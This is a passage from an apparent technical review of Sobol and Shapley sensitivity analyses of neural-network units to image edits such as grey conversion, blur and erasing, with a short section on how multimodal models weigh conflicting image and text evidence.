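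For the variance analysis, Kharyuk and colleagues computed Sobol indices for each unit with all the edits applied in random order. In a second design, they gave each edit a random switch that could turn it off. Because this made an edit's settings depend on its switch, they computed Shapley effects instead of Sobol indices.

Some units deep in the networks still responded strongly to simple image edits. One late unit in AlexNet was sensitive to grey conversion and saturation, and one in ResNet18 was sensitive to shifting and local blur. The Shapley effects also showed structured patterns of sensitivity to mirroring, even though mirroring hardly changed accuracy. So even when a feature explains a large share of a unit's variance, the network's decision may not rely on that feature, because later layers may cancel the change.

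To test the indices, Kharyuk and colleagues interfered with the activations:

1. Take the sensitivity map for one edit, say grey conversion, and use it to weaken or strengthen the activations.
2. Measure accuracy on original photographs and on photographs with an edit, for many versions of this mask.
3. Compute the correlation between the two series of accuracies.
4. Repeat for every pairing of a mask with an edit.

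Kharyuk and colleagues expected the lowest correlation when the mask and the edit matched, since both would then disturb the same units. First-order Sobol indices and Shapley effects passed this test best for blur, grey conversion, erasing and hue, though not in every network. In ResNet18, for example, the Shapley masks did not single out grey conversion. Total Sobol indices failed in most cases. They suggest this is because a total index includes all of an edit's interactions, which makes the maps for different edits harder to tell apart.

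The test provides only indirect support. No features were planted, so nobody knew in advance which units depended on which feature. The expected result also relies on an assumption about how two disturbances combine.

In a second test, Kharyuk and colleagues checked whether the indices could identify the classes most sensitive to an edit. For erasing, AlexNet's most sensitive classes included "screen", "television" and "monitor", which all contain a plain rectangle, much like the erased block. They took the activations most sensitive to erasing, multiplied them by 1.5, and compared the network's top five predictions with the five most sensitive classes. The overlap was 0.07 when they changed the top half of the activations and 0.14 when they changed only the top tenth. Two lists of five with one class in common have an overlap of 0.11, so the match was modest. For most other edits, the overlap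 was below 0.02.

Some of the class results look like sampling error. In VGG11, the class "cliff dwelling" had the highest first-order index for contrast, saturation, hue, mirroring and local blur. Mirroring alone was estimated to explain 16% of the variance in that class's score, although mirroring a photograph hardly affects VGG11's accuracy. All of these indices came from the same samples, so a few unusual samples could have raised them together. Confidence intervals would help to show whether the results are sampling error.

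### Models that also read text

Multimodal models take both images and text, so the colour of an object in an image can also conflict with the colour that language would lead a model to expect. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes two preference tests, one of which used images with this conflict. The models named the colour shown for 64 to 79% of clean images and gave the usual colour or some other answer for the rest.

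In the other test, an image and a sentence gave slightly different values for the same quantity. The researchers calculated how much weight each model gave to the image, and used its errors with each source alone to calculate how much it should have given. The actual weights ranged from 0.01 to 0.49, and the ideal weights from 0.15 to 0.54. The two models that fell furthest below the ideal, Idefics3-8B and Phi-4-multimodal, were also the worst at reading the value from the image. A sensitivity analysis of image features in such a model needs to keep the text fixed and report it, because the wording can change how much the image matters.
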